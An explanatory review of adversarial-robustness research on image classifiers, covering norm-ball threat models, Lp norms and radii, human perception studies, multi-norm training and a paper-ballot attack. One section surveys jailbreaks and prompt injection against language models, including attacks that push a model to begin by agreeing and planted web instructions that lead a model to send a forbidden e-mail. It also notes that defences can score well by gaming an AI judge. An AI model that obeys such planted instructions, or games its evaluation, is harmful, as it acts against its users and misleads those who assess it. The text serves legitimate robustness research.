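Papers that cite security as a motivation often describe an attacker who makes tiny changes to a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues respond with a photograph of a stop sign lying on the ground. An attacker could knock the sign over or put a bag over it. Knocking it over requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Wind also blows signs over, so the car's designers have to deal with missing signs however robust the classifier is.

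The standard reply is that a classifier which fails on tiny changes will also fail against attackers with more freedom. Carlini and colleagues consider this almost certain. It follows logically if the attacker can submit any picture in the region, because the attacker can then use any error there. A pirate who uploads a video file has that much control, but someone who defaces a stop sign doesn't, because the camera, the distance and the light also affect the pixels that reach the classifier. Mangal and colleagues sum up the objection by calling the norm-bounded model too weak in one respect, since real attackers can make larger changes, and too strong in another, since they may not fully control the input.

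A classifier must therefore pass the test to resist attackers who control the pixels, and it is plausible, but not certain, that it must also pass to resist other attackers. The test covers only the classifier, not the system around it. A website that bans people for uploading forbidden pictures, and lets its users report the ones that get through, may be secure enough with a weak classifier.

Many attackers make their inputs from scratch, so they have no test point to stay close to. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a spam image that a spammer made this way to get past a filter. They also describe people who fooled a phone app for recognising hot dogs, apparently without any expertise in machine learning, with pictures that included a dachshund in a hot-dog costume.

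Carlini accepts that attackers can make very large changes or come up with an entirely new input. He studies bounded attacks because they are harder, and someone who can fool a classifier within tight limits can also fool it within looser ones. This is a good argument for using the test to expose weak classifiers, but it gives no reason to trust a classifier that passes.

Gilmer and colleagues demonstrated the problem on an MNIST network that Mądry's team had trained to withstand L∞ perturbations of up to 0.3. The network had kept more than 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks Mądry's team tried. Gilmer and colleagues reduced its accuracy to zero by leaving each digit and its immediate surroundings alone and changing the rest of the background freely. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also typically caused an error within about six tries. People could still read the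 digits. Enlarging the norm ball would not have solved the problem, because a ball large enough to contain the altered backgrounds would also contain pictures of other digits.

These results count against one of the original hopes for the test. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended the norm ball as a toy problem whose solution would carry over to other problems. By 2018 the best solutions amounted to training directly on the norm ball and did not seem to carry over. Mangal and colleagues still consider robustness in norm balls a minimal requirement for security-critical uses and a foundation for other kinds of robustness. The MNIST results are compatible with its being a minimal requirement, but they show that a classifier can meet it and still be very easy to fool.

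An attacker who can choose among ordinary pictures may not need to alter any of them. The attacker can submit unaltered pictures until the classifier gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Many defences against small perturbations make this attack easier because they reduce accuracy on unaltered pictures.

Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on this point, in a passage of the same paper. He argued that the number of errors matters less to security than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. A gradient-based perturbation causes errors predictably, and the same altered picture often fools other networks as well. He recommended weighing clean accuracy against robust accuracy according to the conditions in which people will use the classifier. If a share p of the pictures comes from attackers who stay inside the region, the classifier's overall accuracy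 is

(1 − p) × clean accuracy + p × robust accuracy.

Suppose an ordinary CIFAR-10 network has a clean accuracy of 95% and a robust accuracy of zero. The adversarially trained network of Schmidt and colleagues scored about 87% and 47% on the same measures. If a fraction p of the pictures came from attackers, the two networks would be equally accurate overall when 0.08 × (1 − p) = 0.47 × p, so the adversarially trained network would do better only if p were above about 14.5%. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar comparison, in which one defence was worth using only if attackers supplied at least 7.1% of the inputs.

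### Motives other than security

Carlini and colleagues describe two ways the test can be useful even if no attacker exists, one of which is to look for rare accidents. If a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but a search aimed at errors might find it. They argue that if a powerful adversary can't make a system fail, unforeseen random events are unlikely to either. For the bounded test, this argument applies only to accidents inside the region, and fog or a tilted camera usually changes a picture by far more than a small norm ball allows.

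The other use is to compare classifiers with people. Some networks match or exceed human accuracy on ordinary pictures but do no better than guessing after changes that people hardly notice. Carlini and colleagues take this as a sign that networks and people make decisions in fundamentally different ways. The comparison requires only that the changes preserve the true label. It doesn't matter whether a real attacker would respect the limit, so the stop sign objection doesn't apply. Gilmer and colleagues themselves suggest presenting research on small perturbations as a contribution to machine learning instead of security.

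### Language models, where attackers have no bound

Research on language models, which generate text, gives some idea of what happens when the search has no bound. A common attack on these models is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce harmful text despite its safeguards. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that such problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the bounded test for images.

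Researchers bound the search when attacking image classifiers because the right label depends on the picture. Replacing a cat with a dog changes the right label, so it isn't an interesting attack. Researchers adopted norm balls to keep the picture looking much the same, so that the original label still applies. In contrast, a language model should never produce certain harmful text, whatever the input. Researchers testing for such text have no label to preserve, so they almost always let the attacker submit any text.

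When attackers can use any input, it is hard to say which attacks count. An attacker who pastes in a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it will get harmful text, but nobody learns anything from this, and researchers have no agreed rule for excluding such cases. Searching is also harder. Automated attacks that follow the gradient outperform people on images, but text consists of separate symbols, and the number of possible inputs is practically endless. Attackers often settle for a substitute goal, such as making the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing to help. Rando and colleagues report that human experts still found stronger attacks than automated methods did, so a failed automated search is weak evidence that a model is robust.

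Defences for image classifiers could use the stated limit, either by training on the worst inputs within it or by proving that the classifier made no errors there. Developers of language models mostly train against known attacks or add filters. Researchers often measure the results by having another language model judge whether the output is harmful. A defence that filters outputs in much the same way as the judge can then get a nearly perfect score even if it fails on prompts that the judge gets wrong.

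Not all of these difficulties come from the missing bound. Limiting an attacker to ten changed words, for example, would not settle what counts as harmful. In prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a web page or other material that a model reads during a task. This attack allows a cleaner comparison because success is often easy to check, for example by seeing whether the model sent a forbidden e-mail. Rando and colleagues still find it hard to define a standard test problem, since the attacker can write almost anything and can spread the attack over several exchanges. This supports the case for a fixed region, although prompt injections also target larger systems with many parts, which are harder to test than a single classifier.

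Rando and colleagues also consider the opposing view, that researchers have dropped artificial limits because they are finally working on real security problems. Researchers could still define limited problems for language models, for instance by confining the attacker to a prefix of fixed length. Rando and colleagues recommend well-defined sub-problems for scientific work, and accept looser demonstrations where the potential harm is clear and immediate. They note that even a precisely defined problem, robustness to small image perturbations, remains largely unsolved after a decade of research.

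## Measuring distance between images

If the region around the test point is a norm ball, the choice of norm determines how an attacker can change the image. A small L∞ radius lets the attacker change every pixel slightly, while a small L0 radius lets the attacker change a few pixels to any colour.

L2 lies between these extremes. On a CIFAR-10 image, an L2 radius of 0.5 lets an attacker change one value by half its full range, 100 values by about 13 pixel steps each, or all 3,072 values by about 2.3 steps each. At the common L1 radius of 12, the attacker can change 12 values by their full range or all 3,072 values by about one step each.

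### Shapes of the balls

For an image with only two pixel values, a perturbation is a point in a plane. The L∞ ball is a square, the L2 ball is a disc, and the L1 ball is a square standing on one corner. The L0 ball of radius 1 is a cross made of the two axes, since only one value can change. With three values, the first three shapes become a cube, an ordinary ball and an octahedron. With 3,072 values, the L∞ ball has 2^3072 corners, one for each pattern of upward and downward changes. The L1 ball has only 6,144, because each corner puts the whole change on a single value.

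Pixel values also have to stay between 0 and 1, which cuts off part of the ball. The remaining part of an L∞ ball is still a box, in which value x_i can lie anywhere from max(0, x_i − ε) to min(1, x_i + ε). A black pixel can only get lighter and a white one can only get darker, so if an MNIST digit consists entirely of pure black and pure white, each of its 784 values keeps half its interval and only 1/2^784 of the ball's volume remains. Cutting an L2 or L1 ball in this way leaves a more awkward shape, whose boundary comes partly from the ball and partly from the limits on pixel values.

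### Comparing radii

For a picture with d values and any p smaller than q, the sizes of a perturbation r in two norms satisfy

‖r‖_q ≤ ‖r‖_p ≤ d^(1/p − 1/q) · ‖r‖_q.

The left-hand inequalities become equalities when only one value changes, and the right-hand ones when every value changes by the same amount. For L2 and L∞ on CIFAR-10, the factor is √3,072, or about 55. The worst L∞ perturbation in the linear example lay at a corner of the ball of radius 8/255, so its L2 size was 1.74, about three and a half times the usual L2 radius of 0.5. Most of the rest of the ball is also outside that radius. Ignoring the pixel limits, a point picked at random from the L∞ ball is typically at an L2 distance of about 1.0 from the center.

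| Ball around a CIFAR-10 picture | Largest L∞ size in the ball | Largest L2 size | Largest L1 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, radius 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 |
| L2, radius 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 27.7 |
| L1, radius 12 | 1 | 3.46 | 12 |
| L0, radius 8 | 1 | 2.83 | 8 |

The last two rows assume that no value can change by more than 1. The conversion also depends on the size of the picture. For an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values, a corner of the L∞ ball of radius 8/255 is at an L2 distance of 12.2, so the same two radii compare very differently at this size.

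Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, use these inequalities to show that neither ball contains the other when ε_p is larger than ε_q but smaller than d^(1/p − 1/q) · ε_q. The L∞, L2 and L1 radii in the table meet this condition. Croce and Hein also attacked normally trained networks in L1 and L∞. None of the adversarial examples from one ball lay in the other, so each attack found errors that the other could not have found.

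### Why L∞ became the default

Goodfellow and colleagues justified L∞ by the limited precision of digital images. An 8-bit file discards differences smaller than one step in pixel value, so a classifier's output shouldn't change if every value changes by less than that. L∞ likewise limits the change to each value separately. However, this argument only justifies radii below 1/255, and most later work used larger ones.

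L∞ is also convenient for attacks, which usually alternate between two operations. They take a step that raises the loss, then project the result, which means moving it to the nearest point of the region if it has left. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, give the steepest step for each norm:

- For L∞, move every value by the same amount, in the direction of the sign of its gradient. This is the step that turned the panda into a gibbon.
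- For L2, move along the gradient itself.
- For L1, put the whole change on the value with the largest gradient.

The L1 step is inefficient because it changes one value at a time. Tramèr and Boneh designed a replacement that changes a chosen fraction of the values at once, namely those with the largest gradients.

Projecting a perturbed image back into the allowed region is simplest for L∞. The attack clips each value to an interval that enforces both the radius and the pixel range. For an L2 ball, it scales down the whole perturbation and then handles the pixel range separately. An L1 ball needs a special algorithm, and *L1 Projections with Box Constraints* (2010) develops one for the case where each value also has upper and lower limits. Adversarial training repeats these operations many times for every training image, so simple projections greatly reduce the computation needed.

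Goodfellow later gave a different reason. He wanted the region to be as large as possible without including images of another class, so he measured some distances between MNIST digits to see which norm best allowed this. He left out the 1s because many look like 7s.

| Pair of pictures | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 4 and a 9, the nearest pair in L2 | 110 | 21.7 | 2.83 | 1.0 |
| A 4 and a 9, the nearest pair in L∞ | 121 | 34.0 | 3.82 | 0.76 |
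| A 4 and the same 4 with random noise of up to 0.3 | 784 | 116.0 | 4.8 | 0.3 |

The noisy 4 is further from the original in L2 than some 4s are from 9s, but much closer in L∞. Goodfellow attributes this to the L∞ limit, which stops the attacker from concentrating the change on a few pixels to draw or erase a stroke. He adds that L0 and L1 can do better in other examples, and that he mainly wants to discourage L2. His comparison covers only digits in the dataset, so someone might still be able to draw a 9 closer to the 4.

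### Distance and resemblance

None of these norms measures how similar two pictures look. For example, suppose a 32 by 32 picture of alternating black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, is shifted sideways by one pixel, with the pattern continuing at the edge. Every pixel switches between black and white, so all 3,072 values change by the maximum amount. The L∞ distance is 1 and the L2 distance is 55.4, the largest possible for a picture of this size, yet the pattern looks the same. In L2, a plain grey square is only half as far from the original, and a photograph of a frog is also closer than the shifted stripes.

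Neighbouring pixels differ less in ordinary photographs, but Gilmer and colleagues note that a one-pixel shift is still a large perturbation in any Lp norm for most images. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) gives two examples from earlier research, images of a dog and a horse that networks mislabelled after a slight rotation and shift. The altered images still look like the originals, but differ from them by at least 15.83 in L2 distance and at least 0.87 in L∞ distance.

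Sharif and colleagues also tested whether pictures that are close in a norm can look different. They recruited 399 people online and asked each to label 25 pictures, choosing from ten classes. One group saw unaltered pictures. Another saw pictures altered to fool a robust network, and a third saw pictures altered by similar amounts to fool people as well.

For the L0 study, a team member edited digits by hand while checking the network's outputs. In the other two studies, the researchers guided the attacks with SSIM, a similarity score that tends to agree with human judgement. They kept the score high for pictures meant to fool only the network and low for pictures meant to fool people too.

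| Study | People's accuracy, unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST, under 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10, distance 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, CIFAR-10, distance 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The L0 result is the most damaging, because changing about 35 of 784 pixels was enough to turn one digit into another. The other two studies used large limits. The L2 limit of 6 is twelve times the usual radius, and the L∞ limit of 0.1 is more than three times the usual 8/255. These studies show that pictures at the same distance can differ greatly in how recognisable they are, but not that people misread pictures at the usual radii. Sharif and colleagues accept that people might be impossible to fool at smaller limits.

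If the region leaves out a slightly shifted picture of a dog, the test may miss an error, but the errors it finds are still real. If the region includes a picture that people would call a cat but the tester still labels "dog", the test counts a correct answer as an error. Adversarial training on such pictures could teach the network to label them differently than people would.

Choosing another pixel norm doesn't make the distance match human perception well. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) compared several norms with people's judgements of when a change becomes just noticeable. L3 matched best, but still poorly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the norm ball as a threat model and warns against taking it for a full theory of what looks similar.

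### Robustness in one norm at the expense of another

No single norm covers everything that matters, so a developer might want a classifier to be robust under several. Tramèr and Boneh proved that this is sometimes impossible. In their setting, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has d + 1 features. The first feature, x₀, equals y with probability p₀ ≥ 1/2 and −y otherwise. Each of the others is normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α. A classifier can predict y very reliably by combining many of these weak features, although each is almost useless alone.

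Suppose d = 10,000 and α = 3, so that η = 0.03. A classifier that uses only x₀ gives the same answer under any L∞ perturbation smaller than 1, but an L1 perturbation of size 2 can turn x₀ from +1 to −1 and change the answer. Another classifier could add up the 10,000 weak features. For label +1, their sum has a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100, so this classifier is right 99.9% of the time. An L1 perturbation of size 2 moves the sum by at most 2, which rarely changes the answer. An L∞ perturbation of 2η, or 0.06, can move it by 600 and make the classifier wrong 99.9% of the time.

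Combining both kinds of feature doesn't help. Suppose an L1 attacker reverses x₀ in inputs labelled +1, while an L∞ attacker adds 2η to every weak feature in inputs labelled −1. The two sets of altered inputs have exactly the same distribution but opposite labels, so any answer that is right for one set is wrong for the other. The same holds with the labels swapped. A classifier's error rates against the two attacks therefore average at least 50%, so no classifier does better on average than always answering +1.

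Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar, slightly weaker result for L∞ perturbations and small rotations and shifts. They stress that their data are much simpler than real images, so the proof doesn't show that every image classifier faces the same conflict.

They found a milder conflict in experiments on real images. On MNIST, they trained networks against L∞, L1 and L2 perturbations with radii of 0.3, 10 and 2, then attacked 1,000 test digits. They trained one network on whichever of the three attacks was worst for each digit.

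| Training | L∞ | L1 | L2 | Robust to all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| L1 only | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| L2 only | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| Worst of the three | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |

A network as robust in each norm as the specialist trained for that norm could have been robust to L∞, L1 and L2 perturbations at up to 71.8% of the test points. The best network trained for all three reached 52.4%, but part of this gap comes from the training method. The network learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold, which works well against L∞ perturbations. L1 and L2 perturbations can push a few pixels over the threshold, but gradient-based attacks can't find them where the gradient is zero, as it is below the threshold. Training with these attacks therefore missed errors that gradient-free attacks found later.

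On CIFAR-10, with an L∞ radius of 4/255 and an L1 radius of about 7.8, a network trained only against L∞ attacks scored 71.0% against them, and one trained only against L1 attacks scored 66.2% against those. A network trained on the worse of the two attacks for each image scored 65.7% and 62.5%, about five points lower in L∞ and four in L1. It was robust to both attacks at 61.1% of the test points, compared with 16.4% for the network trained only against L∞ attacks.

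Tramèr and Boneh also trained a CIFAR-10 network against L∞ perturbations together with rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to three pixels. Its accuracy was 65.7% when the attacker had to choose one kind of change and 56.0% when the attacker could mix smaller amounts of both.

### Testing several norms at once

Union accuracy is the share of test points at which a classifier is robust in all of several regions. It can't exceed the lowest of the separate scores, as *S2O* (2026) points out, so a low score in one norm makes union accuracy low too. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. Averaged over several norms, their robustness was 12.3 percentage points lower than in L∞ alone, and in the worst norm it was 23.5 points lower. The networks trained against L∞ were consistently weakest in L1.

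Union accuracies are comparable only if the radii match, and some combinations of radii make one of the tests redundant. *S2O* reports results for CIFAR-10 at L∞, L2 and L1 radii of 2/255, 0.5 and 12, and again at 8/255, 1.5 and 12. In the first set, the L∞ test is redundant because the corners of the L∞ ball are at an L2 distance of 0.43 from the test point, so the whole ball lies inside the L2 ball.

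Training on every norm takes a lot of computation, so Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, looked for a way to leave out L2. On CIFAR-10, the largest L2 ball inside the union of the L1 ball of radius 12 and the L∞ ball of radius 8/255 has a radius of only about 0.22. But a linear classifier has a flat decision boundary, so if the boundary misses both balls, it also misses every line segment between them. These segments fill a region that contains an L2 ball of radius 0.61, which is larger than the usual radius of 0.5. Croce and Hein conjectured that roughly the same holds for neural networks.

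One experiment started with a network trained against L∞ attacks. Its accuracy was 48.1% under L∞ attacks, 59.8% under L2 and 7.7% under L1. After three more passes through the training data, using only L1 and L∞ attacks, those figures were 44.3%, 68.1% and 48.7%. Union accuracy, the share of images classified correctly under all three types of attack, rose from 7.7% to 42.2%. Each pass took about a third as long as a pass of training on the worst of all three norms. The same method brought a much larger network's union accuracy above 51%.

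Proofs of robustness show the same imbalance. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (Jiang, Cheung and Singh, 2024) trained CIFAR-10 networks so that a verification program could prove them robust. With radii of 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2, a network trained for L∞ was proved robust at 36.3% of test points in L∞ but only 6.0% in L2. A network trained for L2 was proved robust at 56.5% of points in L2 and none in L∞. These figures may exaggerate the conflict, because a network can be robust at a point where the program finds no proof. The best combined training gave proofs in all three norms (L∞, L2 and L1) for 29.3% of test points, but clean accuracy was only 40.2%.

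Recent defences still lose some of one kind of robustness when they gain another. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) reports that training on whichever was worse, an L∞ perturbation or a spatial distortion, raised accuracy under spatial distortions from 14.9% to 53.7% but lowered accuracy under L∞ perturbations from 51.4% to 45.0%.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, try to avoid the trade-off by using several sets of weights. They train one network against L1 perturbations and another against L∞, then find a curve between the two sets of weights along which the networks also work well. Networks near each end do best in the norm used to train that end, while those in the middle tend to do better in L2. The system combines parts of several of these networks and chooses among them for each image.

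An attacker could try to steer an image to a part of the system that is weak against the attack, so Zhang and Wang exclude networks that do badly in any norm. On CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, their system's union accuracy was 2.4 points higher than that of the strongest earlier method they tested. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, it was 2.1 points higher. Clean accuracy and robust accuracy in each norm also improved.

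## How large the region should be

Robust accuracy can only fall as the radius of the norm ball grows, so almost any accurate classifier passes the test at a tiny radius and every useful classifier fails it at a huge one. In L∞, with pixel values from 0 to 1, an attacker with a radius of 0.5 can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, which a classifier can't label both "cat" and "dog". Useful radii are smaller than this, but how much smaller is less obvious, and most papers take their radius from earlier papers.

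### The customary radii

| Test | Customary radius | Most that one value can change | Where it spread from |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L∞ | 0.3 | 76 steps | Mądry and colleagues, 2017 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 8/255 | 8 steps | Mądry and colleagues, 2017 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.5 | 127 steps, if nothing else changes | Networks released by Mądry's group, 2019 |
| ImageNet, L∞ | 4/255 | 4 steps | Several groups, 2019 |

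Only the MNIST radius has much justification. Goodfellow's team defended 0.25 on the grounds that each MNIST pixel roughly represents ink or no ink, and the same argument covers 0.3. In a digit made of pure black and pure white, a perturbation of 0.3 leaves every dark value at 0.3 or below and every light value at 0.7 or above, so a classifier that first rounds each value to 0 or 1 undoes the whole perturbation. Photographs have no such gap, because their middle tones carry information, and the CIFAR-10 radius is nearly ten times smaller.

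Mądry's team took the L∞ ball from Goodfellow's paper. They did not base the CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255 on measurements of what people see or what cameras record. They published their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks as open challenges in which attackers had to stay within a fixed radius for each dataset. Anyone who wanted comparable numbers then had to use the same radii.

The ImageNet radius has varied more. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio tried values up to 16/255 in 2016. In 2019 Chongli Qin and colleagues reported results at 4/255, and Mądry's group released ImageNet networks trained at 4/255 and 8/255, along with CIFAR-10 networks trained at L2 radii of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The RobustBench leaderboard, which opened in 2020, uses 4/255 for ImageNet and an L2 radius of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. Its maintainers say they started with L∞ and L2 because these were the most studied settings, which is a good reason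 for a leaderboard but doesn't show whether the radii are right.

When many papers use the same radius, readers can mistake it for a research finding. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) describe 8/255 as the well-established "imperceivable" value for CIFAR-10. To support this, they cite a paper on attacks and a paper on the robustness of one type of network, but no study of what people notice.

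### What people notice

If people can't tell an altered picture from the original, they will give both the same label. The correct label therefore stays the same throughout the region if the radius is below the threshold at which people can see a change. An experiment can measure this threshold.

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, recruited 330 people online and showed each of them 50 images, one at a time. The images were ten bird photographs, each shown unaltered and attacked at L∞ radii of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. They measured 224 by 224 pixels, and the attacks targeted one of two neural networks. Participants had to decide whether someone had altered each image.

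They almost always missed the alterations at 1/255, but noticed most of them at 4/255 and more than 80% at 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that a radius of 8/255 may allow perturbations too obvious to count as truly successful attacks, and that robustness at small radii deserves more attention.

The participants had help noticing the noise. The researchers first showed them a clean picture beside one altered at 8/255, then did the same at 1/255, to warn them that some changes would be hard to see. Four out of every five pictures in the test contained noise, and each bird appeared five times, so participants could compare versions from memory. Someone glancing at a bird photograph on a website has none of these advantages and would presumably notice less. The participants had just seen examples of the noise, so they were not entirely untrained, although Redgrave and Czajka write that even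 untrained people can identify the cause of most failures at 8/255.

The participants accepted nearly all of the pictures at 1/255, though, so they weren't simply calling everything altered. A test with examples may also be more realistic for an inspector whose job is to catch tampering.

In a study of face photographs, the noise was harder to see. Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization*, add noise to people's photographs so that image generators can't learn to imitate their faces. They showed 26 volunteers an original next to its altered version and asked which had been altered, with "both images are the same" as a third possible answer. Each volunteer judged 30 pairs at each radius, for 780 judgements per radius.

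| L∞ radius | Bird photographs, one at a time | Face photographs, in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | almost always missed | not tested |
| 4/255 | most noticed | 35.0% correct |
| 8/255 | over 80% noticed | 60.8% correct |
| 16/255 | not tested | 88.3% correct |

The volunteers' 35% score is weak evidence that 4/255 is invisible. Xu and colleagues treat it as chance, because a person picking at random among three answers would be right a third of the time. But every pair contained an altered picture, so "the same" was always wrong, and a volunteer who saw no difference and said so would have scored zero. The 35% could therefore include a fair number of pairs in which people did see the noise.

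The two studies differ in so many ways that it is hard to attribute the gap between their results to any one cause. Xu and colleagues showed participants faces instead of birds, used high-resolution photographs, asked a different question, and added noise designed to disrupt an image generator instead of a classifier. Noise of the same L∞ size can form a faint haze or a regular pattern, and people may notice one much more easily than the other. Visibility also depends on the picture. Neither study used 32 by 32 pictures like those in CIFAR-10, the dataset for which 8/255 is customary. The bird photographs are much closer in size to pictures in ImageNet, for which 4/255 is customary, and most participants could see noise of that strength in the bird photographs.

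Visible noise doesn't make a test invalid. Redgrave and Czajka asked whether people could see the alteration, not whether they could still recognise the bird, and a person can easily notice the noise and still recognise the bird. A radius set at the visibility threshold is small enough, but a larger one may be acceptable too. The threshold matters most when the attacker has to avoid detection, a situation that Gilmer and colleagues argued is rarer than many papers assume.

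### How far apart the classes are

Another approach uses distances within the dataset instead of human judgment. Fawzi and colleagues measure the average distance from a picture to the nearest point where the classifier's answer changes, and compare it with the average distance from a picture to the nearest picture of the other class. They call the classifier not robust if the first distance is far smaller than the second.

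For CIFAR-10 aeroplanes and automobiles, with every image scaled to an L2 length of 1, the average distance to the nearest image of the other class was 0.39, but average perturbations of only 0.03 to 0.06 changed the predictions of five classifiers. The best classifier tested on MNIST 4s and 5s did much better. It had a test error of 0.5%, and the average perturbation needed to change its predictions was 0.32, compared with a distance of 0.72 between those classes.

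These figures are for pictures scaled to an L2 length of 1, which is unusual. A CIFAR-10 picture whose values have a root mean square of one half has an L2 length of 27.7, so scaling it to length 1 shrinks the usual L2 radius of 0.5 to 0.018. That is about a twentieth of the average distance between pictures of aeroplanes and automobiles.

An average distance can be large even when a few pairs are very close together. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, instead found the smallest L∞ distance between two training pictures with different labels in each dataset. Half of this distance is the largest radius at which no two training pictures with different labels have overlapping regions. If their regions overlapped, no classifier could be robust at both pictures.

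| Dataset | Closest pair with different labels | Half of that distance | Radius Yang and colleagues tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.106, or 27/255 | 0.031, or 8/255 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.047, or 12/255 | 0.031, or 8/255 |
| Restricted ImageNet (a subset of the classes) | 0.180 | 0.090, or 23/255 | 0.005 |

The usual radii of 0.3 for MNIST and 4/255 for ImageNet are also below these limits, although the MNIST radius is close to its limit. Test images were slightly further from training images with different labels, at least 0.220 away for CIFAR-10.

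Mistakes in the data can easily distort the minimum distance between pictures with different labels. SVHN has 73,257 training pictures, and one of them appears twice with different labels, so the true minimum is zero. Yang and colleagues got 0.094 after removing the duplicates and one very noisy picture. Restricted ImageNet had three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy pictures.

Yang and colleagues use the separation to prove that accuracy and robustness are compatible. Suppose any two possible pictures of different classes are at least 2r apart, and a classifier assigns each input the class of the nearest possible picture. It classifies an unaltered picture correctly because the picture is at distance zero from its own class. If an attacker moves the picture by less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and, by the triangle inequality, more than r from every other class,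 so the classification doesn't change. With the CIFAR-10 figures, a perturbation of 8/255 leaves the picture at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from any other.

The proof bears on a dispute over whether accuracy and robustness inherently conflict. In 2018 Tsipras and colleagues suggested that they do, after constructing artificial data on which any very accurate classifier must have poor robust accuracy. Yang and colleagues point out that the classes in those data overlap, because random noise can move a member of one class into the other. The standard image datasets have no such overlap at the radii in use, so Yang and colleagues attribute the trade-off to the way people train networks.

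But the classifier in the proof requires a complete list of the possible pictures in every class, which nobody has. Yang and colleagues measured finite datasets, and they accept that new pictures of different classes could be closer together than any pair they found. They argue that such pictures must be rare, since none turned up in the test sets.

The guarantee does not hold for a classifier whose list contains only the training pictures. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) explains that a dataset can be well separated and still contain pictures that are closer to a picture of another class than to any other picture of their own class. A nearest-picture classifier gets these wrong even without an attack.

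Learning a robust classifier can also take far more data than learning an accurate one. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) proves this for linear classifiers on some families of separated data. For these families, the number of examples needed for robustness grows in proportion to the number of values in each input, while the number needed for ordinary accuracy doesn't depend on it.

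The type of classifier matters as well. Fawzi and colleagues prove that if two classes are equally common and a linear classifier makes no errors, the average distance from a picture to the nearest point where the classifier's answer changes is at most half the distance between the average pictures of the two classes. For their aeroplanes and automobiles this limit is only 0.06, because the average aeroplane and the average automobile look much alike. They also give an example with tiny pictures of a single vertical or horizontal line, in which the vertical ones are very slightly brighter. A linear classifier can sort these perfectly by adding up the brightness, but a hardly visible change in brightness fools it. A classifier that multiplies pairs of pixels can detect the direction of the line, so an attacker has to alter the line itself to fool it.

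Neural networks are flexible enough to avoid that limit, but in practice they fall far short of what the separation allows. Yang and colleagues adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network at 8/255. It scored 83.5% on clean test pictures and 43.5% on test pictures under a ten-step attack. Under the same attack, it scored about 93% on its training pictures, and Schmidt and colleagues found a similar gap between training and test accuracy. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, helped some methods and raised the best robust accuracy on test pictures from 48.6% to 52.3%.

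Separation is thus good evidence that 8/255 isn't impossibly large for CIFAR-10, but not that the label stays the same throughout the region. The region could contain a picture that looks like another class to a person, even if no such picture is in the dataset.

### Limits taken from the conditions of use

Some testers know where their classifier will be used and what could go wrong there. Kamal and colleagues study classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a paper ballot. In their scenario, an attacker who has broken into a ballot-printing company adds faint noise to empty bubbles so that the classifier counts them as votes. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) introduced this attack in *Busting the Paper Ballot*. They stress that the bubbles must still look empty, because voters see them before filling in the ballot.

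Ballots had no customary radius, so Kamal and colleagues printed ballot bubbles altered by six attacks at six noise levels each, showed them to six experts in US election security, and let the majority decide which levels were imperceptible. The panel settled on 16/255 in L∞, 2 in L2, 20 in L1, and a single pixel in L0. The tested levels were far apart (the next ones up were 32/255 in L∞ and 200 in L1), so the real threshold of visibility could be well above the chosen value. The panel judged only how the bubbles looked, and nobody derived the limits from how much noise a printer or scanner adds.

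That noise mattered a great deal. Kamal and colleagues attacked 1,000 bubbles, half empty and half filled, then printed and scanned the results and ran the scans through a program that removes printing noise.

| Classifier | L∞, 16/255, digital | L∞, 16/255, printed | L1, 20, digital | L1, 20, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 50.0% | 58.3% | 50.0% | 60.3% |
| VGG-16 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% | 70.8% |
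| ResNet-20 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 97.1% |
| CaiT | 50.0% | 54.0% | 49.9% | 50.1% |

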